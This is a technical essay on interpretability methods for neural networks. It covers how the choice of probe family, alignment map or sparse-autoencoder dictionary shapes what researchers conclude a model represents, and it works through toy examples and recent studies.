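Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that we count only the information that a stated family of readouts can extract. Each readout gives a probability to every possible label, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one, averaged over inputs. Then

usable information = lowest loss without the activation − lowest loss with it

where both minimums are over the chosen family. If the family includes every function, this is ordinary mutual information.

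The four words at the corners of the square show how much the family matters. The class {dog, stones} is a parity, because it contains the words with an even number of negative coordinates. If the four words are equally common, the usable information in bits is:

| Family of readouts | Animacy | Number | {dog, stones} |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate, weighted and turned into a probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
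| Weighted sum of both coordinates, turned into a probability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold on a weighted sum, with any probability on each side | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Weighted sum of both coordinates and their product, turned into a probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third families are both linear, but they give different results for the parity. In the second, any weights that help on some words hurt at least as much on the others, so the best readout gives a probability of 50% whatever the activation. In the third, a threshold can separate dog from the other three words. The readout then classifies dog with certainty and gives each of the others a one-in-three chance of being in the class, which leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty. Describing a probe as linear therefore doesn't fully specify its family.

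Processing can increase usable information, even though it can't increase mutual information. Suppose the next layer has two neurons, ReLU(*x* + *y*) and ReLU(−*x* − *y*). Their values are (2, 0) for dog, (0, 2) for stones and (0, 0) for dogs and stone. A weighted sum can now identify {dog, stones} perfectly, so the second family's usable information about the parity rises from 0 to 1 bit. The total information about which word was the input falls from 2 bits to 1.5, because dogs and stone have become indistinguishable.

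This makes usable information a better description of what a network's layers accomplish. Usable information about a concept can increase from the raw text to a later layer, which is impossible for mutual information. But the definition works for any family of readouts and doesn't specify which one to use.

### Charging for complexity

We can allow complicated probes but count their complexity against them. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver each train an identical probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block.

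Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with two equally common labels. Without a probe, sending the labels takes 1,000 bits. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after seeing 100 examples, the first 100 labels take 100 bits and the other 900 take 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237. If the probe needs 500 examples to reach the same probability, the total is about 576. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the first one's activations made the labels much easier to learn.

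The description length depends on the probe's architecture and training procedure, because these determine which patterns are quick to learn. A probe that includes products of coordinates would learn {dog, stones} as easily as animacy. If training penalises large weights, stretching the activations can also change the description length. The method replaces a sharp limit on the probe with a gradual penalty on complexity, but someone still has to choose which patterns count as simple.

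A cruder way to defend a probe is to point out that it has few parameters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, used a linear classifier together with a small trained change to the model's input embeddings. They argue that a probe this small couldn't solve hard reasoning problems by itself, and they checked this by running the same procedure on a randomly initialised model.

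On most tasks the random model did little better than guessing, which supports Zhang and colleagues' argument. But they describe this baseline as close to guessing, which is wrong for a multiple-choice task that required chains of deductions. The random model scored between 35% and 57% on that task, where guessing would give 25%. The pretrained model scored between 89% and 100%, so pretraining clearly still contributed a lot.

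### Subtracting what the input gives away

Another approach is to allow a powerful probe but subtract what it could achieve from a baseline, such as the model's initial word vectors. Conditional probing, which John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares a probe given only the baseline with one given both the baseline and the activation, and attributes the improvement to the activation.

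Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple facts about the input already allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The probe's result is then

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed the largest one for a quantity it needed to weight the studies properly. On a different distribution of studies, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data revealed less about the quantity, and the share of headroom recovered was about the same (78% before and 82% after). Without the ceiling, the drop in explained variance would have looked like a degraded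 representation, and so would the drop in the gain measured by conditional probing, which roughly halved.

Garg also computed floors for several well-known probing results. Most of the scores below are accuracies, but the one for New York is the share of variance explained.

| What the probe predicts | What the floor uses | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | Letter sequences in the name | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 (two model sizes) |
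| Othello squares: black, white or empty | Who placed each disc, ignoring flips | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs or empty | Who placed each disc, ignoring flips | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Letter and word sequences | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or status | Word sequences in the conversation | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

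The New York and user-attribute results show little beyond what can be read from the text. The user-attribute results can't show that the model lacks the concepts either, because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes. The truth result is much stronger, since the wording of number comparisons doesn't help a readout judge whether translations are true.

The two Othello rows are another case of parity. The model predicts legal moves for both players in turn. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. If the model represents these two facts linearly, colour is their parity, and a linear probe will have trouble reading it. A nonlinear probe recovers 45% of the headroom for colour. Whether the model represents the colours of the discs therefore depends on the probe family.

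Even with a baseline, we still have to choose a family of readouts. If the baseline is the full text and the readouts are unrestricted, adding the activation can't improve the score, because the activation is a function of the text, so the headroom is zero. Garg avoids this by limiting the baseline to simple facts or surface features. But the letters of a place name identify the place, so a powerful enough readout that had learned geography could find the coordinates from them. Garg acknowledges that a richer readout could raise the baseline's floor and lower the share credited to the model.

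### Intervening doesn't avoid the choice

Changing the activations instead of only reading them might avoid these problems. Causal abstraction is a framework for doing this. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

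Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the algorithm on one input, the base, but replace one of the algorithm's variables with the value that variable has on another input, the source. They then make the matching replacement in the network and check whether its output agrees with the algorithm's. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree.

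The experimenter also has to decide which part of the activation corresponds to the variable, and does this with an alignment map. The map is a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, some of which are assigned to the variable. The experimenter replaces those coordinates with the ones from the source, then reverses the map to get an activation that the network can continue from. An alignment map plays much the same role as a probe and, like a probe, can be more or less powerful.

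The four-word network shows what can go wrong. Its next layer uses only the second coordinate to choose "runs" or "run". A different algorithm could use two variables, whether the word is animate and whether it is in {dog, stones}, and output "runs" if the two answers match and "run" otherwise. This algorithm gives the right verb for all four words, although the network doesn't seem to use it.

An alignment map could leave (*x*, *y*) unchanged if *x* is at least 0 and change it to (*x*, −*y*) if *x* is negative. This map is its own inverse. The first new coordinate is positive for animate words, and the second is positive for dog and stones. If we run the network on dogs, at (1, −1), and replace the second new coordinate with the one from stones, we get (1, 1). Reversing the map leaves this unchanged, so the network continues from the activation for dog and outputs "runs". The algorithm does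 too, because both its answers are now yes. Every other replacement also works, so the algorithm passes the test perfectly.

No linear alignment map would allow this. With a linear map, the second coordinate after a replacement is a sum *f*(base) + *g*(source), and the network outputs "runs" when this sum is positive. If we replace the {dog, stones} variable, the algorithm requires *f*(dog) + *g*(dog) and *f*(stone) + *g*(stone) to be positive, but *f*(dog) + *g*(stone) and *f*(stone) + *g*(dog) not to be. This is impossible, because the first two sums have the same total as the last two. As with the probes, restricting the map to linear functions rules out the odd result, but we need to justify the restriction.

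### Any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If we allow every reversible alignment map, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
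4. The network is large enough to assign a separate coordinate to each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers replacements whose values come from real inputs, possibly after earlier replacements. This is the kind that researchers normally use.

The proof constructs a map that stores the right answers. Since the inputs are countable, only countably many activations occur in ordinary runs. There are uncountably many real numbers, so we can give every activation new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole activation on its own. The coordinate assigned to a variable then determines that variable's value, and the spare coordinates keep the information from earlier steps.

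After a replacement, the new coordinates usually form a combination that no ordinary run produces, so the map can send it back to any unused activation. We can work out the algorithm's output from the coordinates, and by the third assumption some activation makes the network produce that output. Small changes to that activation don't change the output, so uncountably many activations would work. We choose a different unused one for each combination, which keeps the map reversible. The network's output then always matches the algorithm's, but we have built the algorithm's computation into the map.

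Such a map could be extremely complicated, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds useful ones. They compared single neurons, rotations and reversible neural networks, whose inputs can be computed exactly from their outputs. Keeping the model's weights fixed, they trained each rotation or reversible network to make the model's outputs match the algorithm's after replacements, then scored it on new cases.

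The first task presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. With reversible networks as alignment maps, this algorithm aligned almost perfectly with all three layers of a small trained network. With rotations, it aligned much better with the first two layers than with the third, which on its own might suggest that the network computes early whether each pair matches and then discards that information. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

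The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given a text such as "Ann and Ben went to a shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If we replace its value with the value from a text where the first person named is the giver, the output should change to "Ben".

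Only the two larger models learned this task. But a reversible network aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size and, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models that had failed to learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model solves the task. They are possible because the test scores only the outputs after a replacement, so the reversible network can supply an ability that the model lacks.

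Choosing which maps to allow poses what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, but if we allow any map, we learn almost nothing from a successful alignment.

### What training changes

Some results suggest that the model still matters, since training reduces how complex the map needs to be. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer reversible network achieved near-perfect alignment throughout training, but simpler maps succeeded only later, roughly as the model itself improved at the task. Reversible networks with one or two layers eventually reached perfect alignment, and rotations came close only by the end.

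The maps also worked on unseen cases, so they hadn't just memorised individual examples. However, in the main language-model experiment the test sentences used names that also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the complex map remained perfect and the rotation did fairly well. This contrast appears in the appendix, while the main text mentions only that the maps fail to generalise to new names. Testing on new names therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without restricting the maps to linear ones.

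Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a philosophical reason to care about this kind of generalisation. They compare the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if "implements" is defined loosely enough. They accept that every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should predict what the network does in new situations.

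For example, suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, using shapes for one pair and faces for the other. If the child compares the two relations, they should also succeed when we replace the faces with arrows that the child can already tell apart. A map that stores an answer for each combination of shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task.

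Geiger and colleagues also report that the maps were hard to find, and that even reversible networks with several layers couldn't learn them. This applies mainly to one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the rest later. For that algorithm, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55%. The map probably lacked the capacity to memorise so many cases. Reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms on this task, so we can't dismiss such maps as too hard to learn.

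Generalisation is a better criterion than simplicity because we want an explanation to hold in new cases. But the result depends on which new cases we try, and two algorithms that agree on all of them will both pass or both fail. The criterion therefore narrows the choice of readout but may leave more than one.

### Is linearity more than a convention?

The best argument for linear readouts comes from the architecture. A neuron or attention head starts by computing weighted sums of the normalised residual stream's coordinates, so a single neuron can respond directly to a linearly readable concept. Geiger and colleagues mention a similar argument from neuroscience, where researchers treat linear decodability as a sign that later brain areas could easily use the information.

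But this argument doesn't single out linear readouts, because an MLP block applies a nonlinear function between two rounds of weighted sums. Two neurons were enough to make the parity of the square linearly readable. If the standard is what the next block can extract, the probe should have the form of an MLP block. If it is what the rest of the model can extract, the probe should be as powerful as all the remaining layers. The architecture gives us a series of probe families, and we still have to decide how many layers to allow.

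Stretching or rotating the activations doesn't change what linear readouts can compute. This is an advantage over readouts of single coordinates, which depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. But readouts that also use products of coordinates share this advantage, because each product in the new coordinates is a weighted sum of products in the old ones.

Experiments with a known answer give more direct support. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the middle pair and at least one other pair match. One algorithm checks "first and middle" and "middle and last", and answers yes if either is true. Another checks the middle pair and "first or last" separately, and answers yes if both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables.

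In a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps aligned that algorithm perfectly at the layer where training had placed its variables, and aligned the second only about 75% of the time. In a network trained to use the second, they aligned the first about 65% of the time. Reversible networks, which are more powerful maps, aligned both algorithms almost perfectly in both cases, so only the linear maps identified the right algorithm. However, the training had forced the variables into fixed groups of neurons, so a linear map was bound to be suitable. The experiment shows that linear maps work when the encoding is linear, but not how often networks use such encodings.

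The two papers disagree about the evidence for nonlinear encodings. Sutter and colleagues describe it as strong, while Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. They do cite a small recurrent network that stores a sequence in layers of different sizes, like an onion, so that no fixed direction corresponds to a position.

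Part of the disagreement is about the word "linear". Some language models place the days of the week around a circle. No single direction gives the day, but the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. Within that plane, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. The representation counts as linear only if a concept may be a subspace with several dimensions rather than a single direction.

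A linear readout may also be imprecise when the model has more features than dimensions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound for the interference. If *F* features share *d* dimensions and we scale each readout to give 1 for its own feature, the average squared response to each other feature is at least

(*F* − *d*) / (*d*(*F* − 1))

With 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.00018, so a typical unwanted response is at least 1.4% of the wanted one. Each unwanted response is small, but they add up when many features are active. A threshold can often still separate cases where a concept is present from cases where it is absent, so unwanted responses are a bigger problem for claims about how strongly the concept is present.

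The evidence makes linearity a reasonable working assumption for trained transformers. It matches the first step of their computation, and in experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps followed what a model had learned more closely than powerful maps did. But they admit that they can't turn this result into a formal argument, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of a task. For a particular concept, choosing a linear readout is mostly a convention unless linearity has been tested, for example with names or wordings that the map has never seen.

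Even a justified restriction to linear maps wouldn't rule out mistakes. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that a linear alignment map can combine features that are causally unrelated in the model so that they behave like the variable an experimenter is looking for. In one test, a map that combined a rotation with a more general linear transformation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Intervening with this map changed the verb as predicted, but through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

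## Does the model's own use of its activations single out one readout?

We could use the readouts the model already has instead of choosing one ourselves. On this view, the right readout is the one that the later layers apply to the activations. In the four-word network, for example, the next layer's output depends on grammatical number but not on animacy. This is probably the strongest reply to the underdetermination argument, because every trained model has later layers. But in a large network we first have to find out what those layers read, and even then more than one inventory of concepts may fit.

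### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers distinguish two things that people call a model's features. Features of the activations best summarise how the activations at a layer are distributed, and give the shortest description of them. Features of the model are the ones that its later layers compute with, and give the simplest diagram of how the parts of the network affect one another. These researchers argue, using simple examples, that studying one layer in isolation tends to reveal features of the activations.

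Suppose a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and computes 3*x* + 2*y*. In all its data, the points (*x*, *y*) happen to lie on a circle. We could describe each input by a single angle, and a probe could learn to read that angle from the activations. But the network would also compute 3*x* + 2*y* for a point off the circle, so the angle is a fact about the data and not about the network. Looking at several layers together doesn't necessarily reveal this, because a layer that only rotated the points would preserve the circle.

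Another model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. We could describe its activations with features for blue, red, square and circle, two of which are active for each object, or with one feature for each combination, only one of which is active. A method that minimises the number of active features will produce the combination features, even though the later layers use colour and shape separately.

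The same method can also prefer the factors. Suppose each input contains *k* colours and *k* shapes, and a combination is active whenever both its parts are. Then *k*² combinations are active, but only 2*k* factors. With three colours and three shapes, that makes 9 combinations and 6 factors, so the method would choose the factors. It does not check what the later layers do in either case.

In the third example, ten neurons approximate *x*² for *x* between 0 and 10. They could do this by computing ReLU(*x*), ReLU(*x* − 1) and so on up to ReLU(*x* − 9), which the next layer combines:

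*x*² ≈ ReLU(*x*) + 2 ReLU(*x* − 1) + … + 2 ReLU(*x* − 9)

For *x* = 3 this gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, and the sum is exact at every whole number. The next layer uses only one direction in a ten-dimensional space, with weights (1, 2, …, 2), although the activations vary in all ten dimensions. If *x* is spread evenly, ReLU(*x* − 9) is zero for nine-tenths of the inputs, so a method that finds directions of large variation gives it very little weight, even though the next layer gives it twice the weight of ReLU(*x*).

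Here we can look up the weights, or measure how the output responds to a small change in each neuron. This is harder when a layer computes many functions at once. If 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 functions and each function used ten neurons, every neuron would contribute to 20 functions on average. Most directions in the layer's activation space would be by-products, and many might look meaningful because they vary with the input to some function.

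One objection is that we can sort the candidates afterwards by changing each feature during a run and discarding those that have no effect. This provides some evidence, but a direction that is merely close to one the model uses will also have an effect, and we rarely know exactly what the right direction should do.

Another objection is that either description may serve. Red squares and red circles together make up everything red, so we can work out the effect of red from the effects of the combinations. The reply is that the list of neuron values also describes the activations completely, and in principle we could work out everything else from that too. The task is to find the right way to combine the values, which requires information about later layers. This reply seems right if we want to know which features the model uses. If we only want a description that people can understand, the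 objection stands, because "red square" is much easier to understand than a neuron's value.

It can also be unclear which features the later layers use. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Any weighted sum of its coordinates is then a colour term plus a shape term. But a neuron that computes ReLU(blue + square − 1), where blue and square are each 1 if present and 0 if not, is active only for blue squares. Whether the model uses factors (colour and shape) or combinations (such as blue square) therefore depends on whether we look at the neuron before or after the ReLU.

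### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

The criticism applies especially to sparse autoencoders, which learn their features from the activations at one layer. An autoencoder first turns an activation *h* into a long list *f* of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of *f* determines how much of that direction to add. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, averaged over many activations:

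|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity, with λ setting the balance. The columns must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could lower the second term without making *f* sparser, by shrinking *f* and stretching the columns. A popular variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *f*. Researchers then label each feature by reading texts on which it is active. Neither version of the loss depends on what the model's later layers do.

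*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether the resulting features are canonical, meaning unique, complete and impossible to break down further. It compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. For instance, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that the 768-feature one lacked. Adding other features made the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already captured.

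To test whether the features could be broken down, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one of the dictionaries. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, things related to Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. Like the first autoencoder, the second is trained to find sparse descriptions, so this split doesn't show that the model builds Einstein out of these parts. The experiment gives us good reason to doubt that the larger dictionary is canonical, but little reason to think the smaller one is canonical instead.

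### Do separate training runs find the same features?

Dictionary size is a choice, so perhaps we should expect it to affect which features an autoencoder learns. But if there is one correct dictionary and the method finds it, the random seed that sets the initial weights should not affect them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

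Runs shared only 42% of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. After nine runs on the Pythia model, around 35% of a run's features had no match in any other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses many features that people would find meaningful. Longer training and using the sparsity penalty instead of TopK increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

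In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features reappeared more often across runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the lower ones, since the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

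They also found that the stable features matter more for next-word predictions. They replaced the model's activations with reconstructions that lacked some of the features, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words. As a group, they occupied similar regions of the space in every run, which suggests that the runs produced different axes for the same region. But this region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so finding it again is a much weaker result than finding individual features again.

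Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the model uses the features. All the runs share the same activations and objective, so a circle in the data could reappear in every run. The effect on next-word predictions is more relevant, but it is evidence about large groups of features rather than individual ones.

### What the usual tests miss

We can check whether an autoencoder finds the right features by building activations from features we already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When every feature was equally common, the TopK variant recovered 99.9% of them. Three other variants recovered almost none, although they accounted for about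 two-thirds of the variance.

When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other variants recovered 7 to 9%, mostly the common ones. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right. Stability may not be a reliable guide either, since TopK was the most accurate variant here but one of the less stable in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

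Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random. These scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on how well people's concepts matched single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on how well language models could explain the features (0.87 against 0.90). But one of the three versions was only partly random in its directions, because each direction could move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed above 0.8. At that limit, the learned component is 0.6 times the direction's full length, which is a lot in a space where random directions barely overlap.

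Models with random weights provide more direct evidence. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They used a language model to describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. For the larger models, the scores were similar for the trained and random versions. A random network still gives different words different activations, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words.

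The features in later layers did differ, responding to a wider range of words in trained models than in random ones, where they stayed tied to one or a few. The tests can therefore miss a real effect of training. But a random network's activations have features that can be clearly described, even though the network hasn't learned to use any of them. Critics of one-layer methods describe this same gap between the features found in a model's activations and the features the model uses.

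### Taking features from outputs or weights

One way to close the gap is to train the autoencoder to preserve the model's output instead of only the activation, as *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) does. This training doesn't reward the autoencoder for describing a circle that the later layers ignore. Training runs with two different seeds gave similar results, but two seeds are weak evidence that the dictionary is unique. Preserving the output also doesn't determine whether the autoencoder uses colours and shapes or their combinations, because both descriptions preserve it.

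Another approach is to take apart the weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple components, each with a direction *v* that it reads and a direction *u* that it writes:

*Wh* ≈ *g*₁(*v*₁ᵀ*h*)*u*₁ + *g*₂(*v*₂ᵀ*h*)*u*₂ + …

The factor *g* is zero when a component plays no important part in processing the current input. Each *v* is a readout in the sense we need, and it belongs to the model. In the example with ten neurons, the output weights have only one component, which reads the direction (1, 2, …, 2).

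*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies a method of this kind to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The components must add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible should matter for any one input. Switching off any combination of the others must not change the output. To enforce this, training searches for the combinations that change the output most.

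That last requirement makes the method less likely to split a component needlessly. Suppose two components read the same direction and each performed the whole computation, one for letters and the other for digits. Leaving both on would perform the computation twice and change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than with activation-based methods.

Weights still leave some choice, because a matrix can be written as a sum of simple components in many ways. Suppose a layer passes on the two coordinates of the four-word square unchanged. We could describe it as one component that reads *x* (animacy) and one that reads *y* (number), or as one that reads *x* + *y* and one that reads *x* − *y*. The sum is zero for *dogs* and *stone*, and the difference is zero for *dog* and *stones*.

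Both pairs add up to the same matrix. If later layers need both coordinates, the first description uses two components for every word and the second uses only one. A rule that favours fewer components per word would therefore select the second, and the unused component could be switched off safely for each word. This is the same problem as with colours and shapes, but in the weights. More varied inputs might remove the second description's advantage, but then the choice depends on the data as well as the weights.

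We also can't determine what a component stands for just from what it reads. Two classifiers could have identical weights even if one receives descriptions of cats and dogs and the other receives safe and dangerous requests. We can learn from the later layers which distinctions among activations the model uses, but to connect those distinctions to words such as "dangerous", we also need to know which inputs produce which activations.

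### Interventions can open a pathway

If we suspect that the model uses a direction, we can test this by changing the activation along it and watching the output. In the last section, a linear map passed this test by using a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how this can happen with a single direction.

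Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a singular word and −1 for a plural word, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. We run the model on a plural word, whose activation is (−1, 0), and replace its value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the value from a singular word, whose activation is (1, 0). This value is −1/√2 for the plural word and 1/√2 for the singular word, so the replacement adds (1, 1) to the activation, which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes.

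The ignored coordinate differed between the words, and the unused coordinate produced the effect. Copying either one alone would have done nothing, but copying along the diagonal combines them, which makes it look as if the model reads number along that direction.

They found a real case in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing which of two people receives an object. Copying the activation along a trained direction in one MLP block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. But copying the block's entire activation strengthened the preference by 8%, which is suspicious because the entire activation includes whatever lies along that direction. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

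A direction in the residual stream did much better, reducing the preference by 141%. On average, the model then favoured the other name, though less strongly than it had favoured the right one. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 128%. Earlier work on this task had also identified the attention heads that should read the information there. Interventions can therefore distinguish a good candidate from a bad one, but we need to check which part of the change produces the effect.

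### Information that the model seems not to use

We can also test whether a model uses information by removing it. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information about a property that linear probes can extract from a model's activations and then measures how the model's predictions change. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of how much the model relied on the property.

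Recent studies examine cases where a model answers wrongly but a probe can find the right answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), a prompt gives one key the value "apple" and another the value "banana", with filler text in between, and asks for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong value, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against a chance rate of about 2%. With twice as much filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. Karim and colleagues describe the information as present but not used.

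However, a model can answer wrongly even when the information needed to answer correctly reaches its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the right answer *Z* is 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. But that score is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so anyone who sees the scores can tell which answer is right.

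They tested whether Pythia-1.4B actually loses information in its last step by training one decoder on its final activations and another on its scores for the possible answers. On the fully trained model's errors, the first decoder was right 14% of the time and the second 18%, and their prediction losses showed no clear difference. These results don't support the idea that the information disappears in the last step, though with only 20 training examples for each answer, the decoders could have missed a real difference.

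In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran a much larger set of trials, asking Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The smallest model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. They compared a probe with the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", using AUC, the chance that a valid conclusion ranks above an invalid one.

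| | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| AUC of the model's own scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after moving the threshold | 81% | 93% | 94% |

The model's scores therefore contained most of the information that the probe could extract. The smallest model gave "yes" too high a score in every case, and moving one threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's partly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no".

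The probe may also be detecting something other than validity. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, so part of the signal was probably how plausible the conclusion sounded. Sometimes, though, a probe did detect more than the scores did. When the smallest model had to follow a short path on a grid, the probe had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the scores.

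Whether information counts as used therefore depends on which output we look at. In the smallest Qwen3 model, validity had no effect on the answer but a large effect on the scores. If the right readout is the one the model applies, we have to say whether that readout is the weights that produce the scores or the whole process that ends in "yes".

Steering doesn't remove this ambiguity. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the activation of the fully trained Pythia-1.4B towards the answer that a probe had read, which corrected 174 of 271 errors. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. The later layers therefore respond to the probe's direction, but the push was half as long as the activation, so the result doesn't show that those layers rely on that direction in normal operation.

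### Different steering vectors with the same effect

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one such vector. For small changes, the effect of adding α*v* to an activation *h* is roughly

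scores(*h* + α*v*) ≈ scores(*h*) + α*Jv*

where the matrix *J* records how each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If *v*₀ is a direction that the later layers ignore, then *Jv*₀ = 0 and *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*. The vectors *v* and *v* + *v*₀ therefore have the same effect. In the four-word network, adding (0, 2) or (5, 2) to *dogs* changes the verb in the same way, because the next layer reads only the second coordinate.

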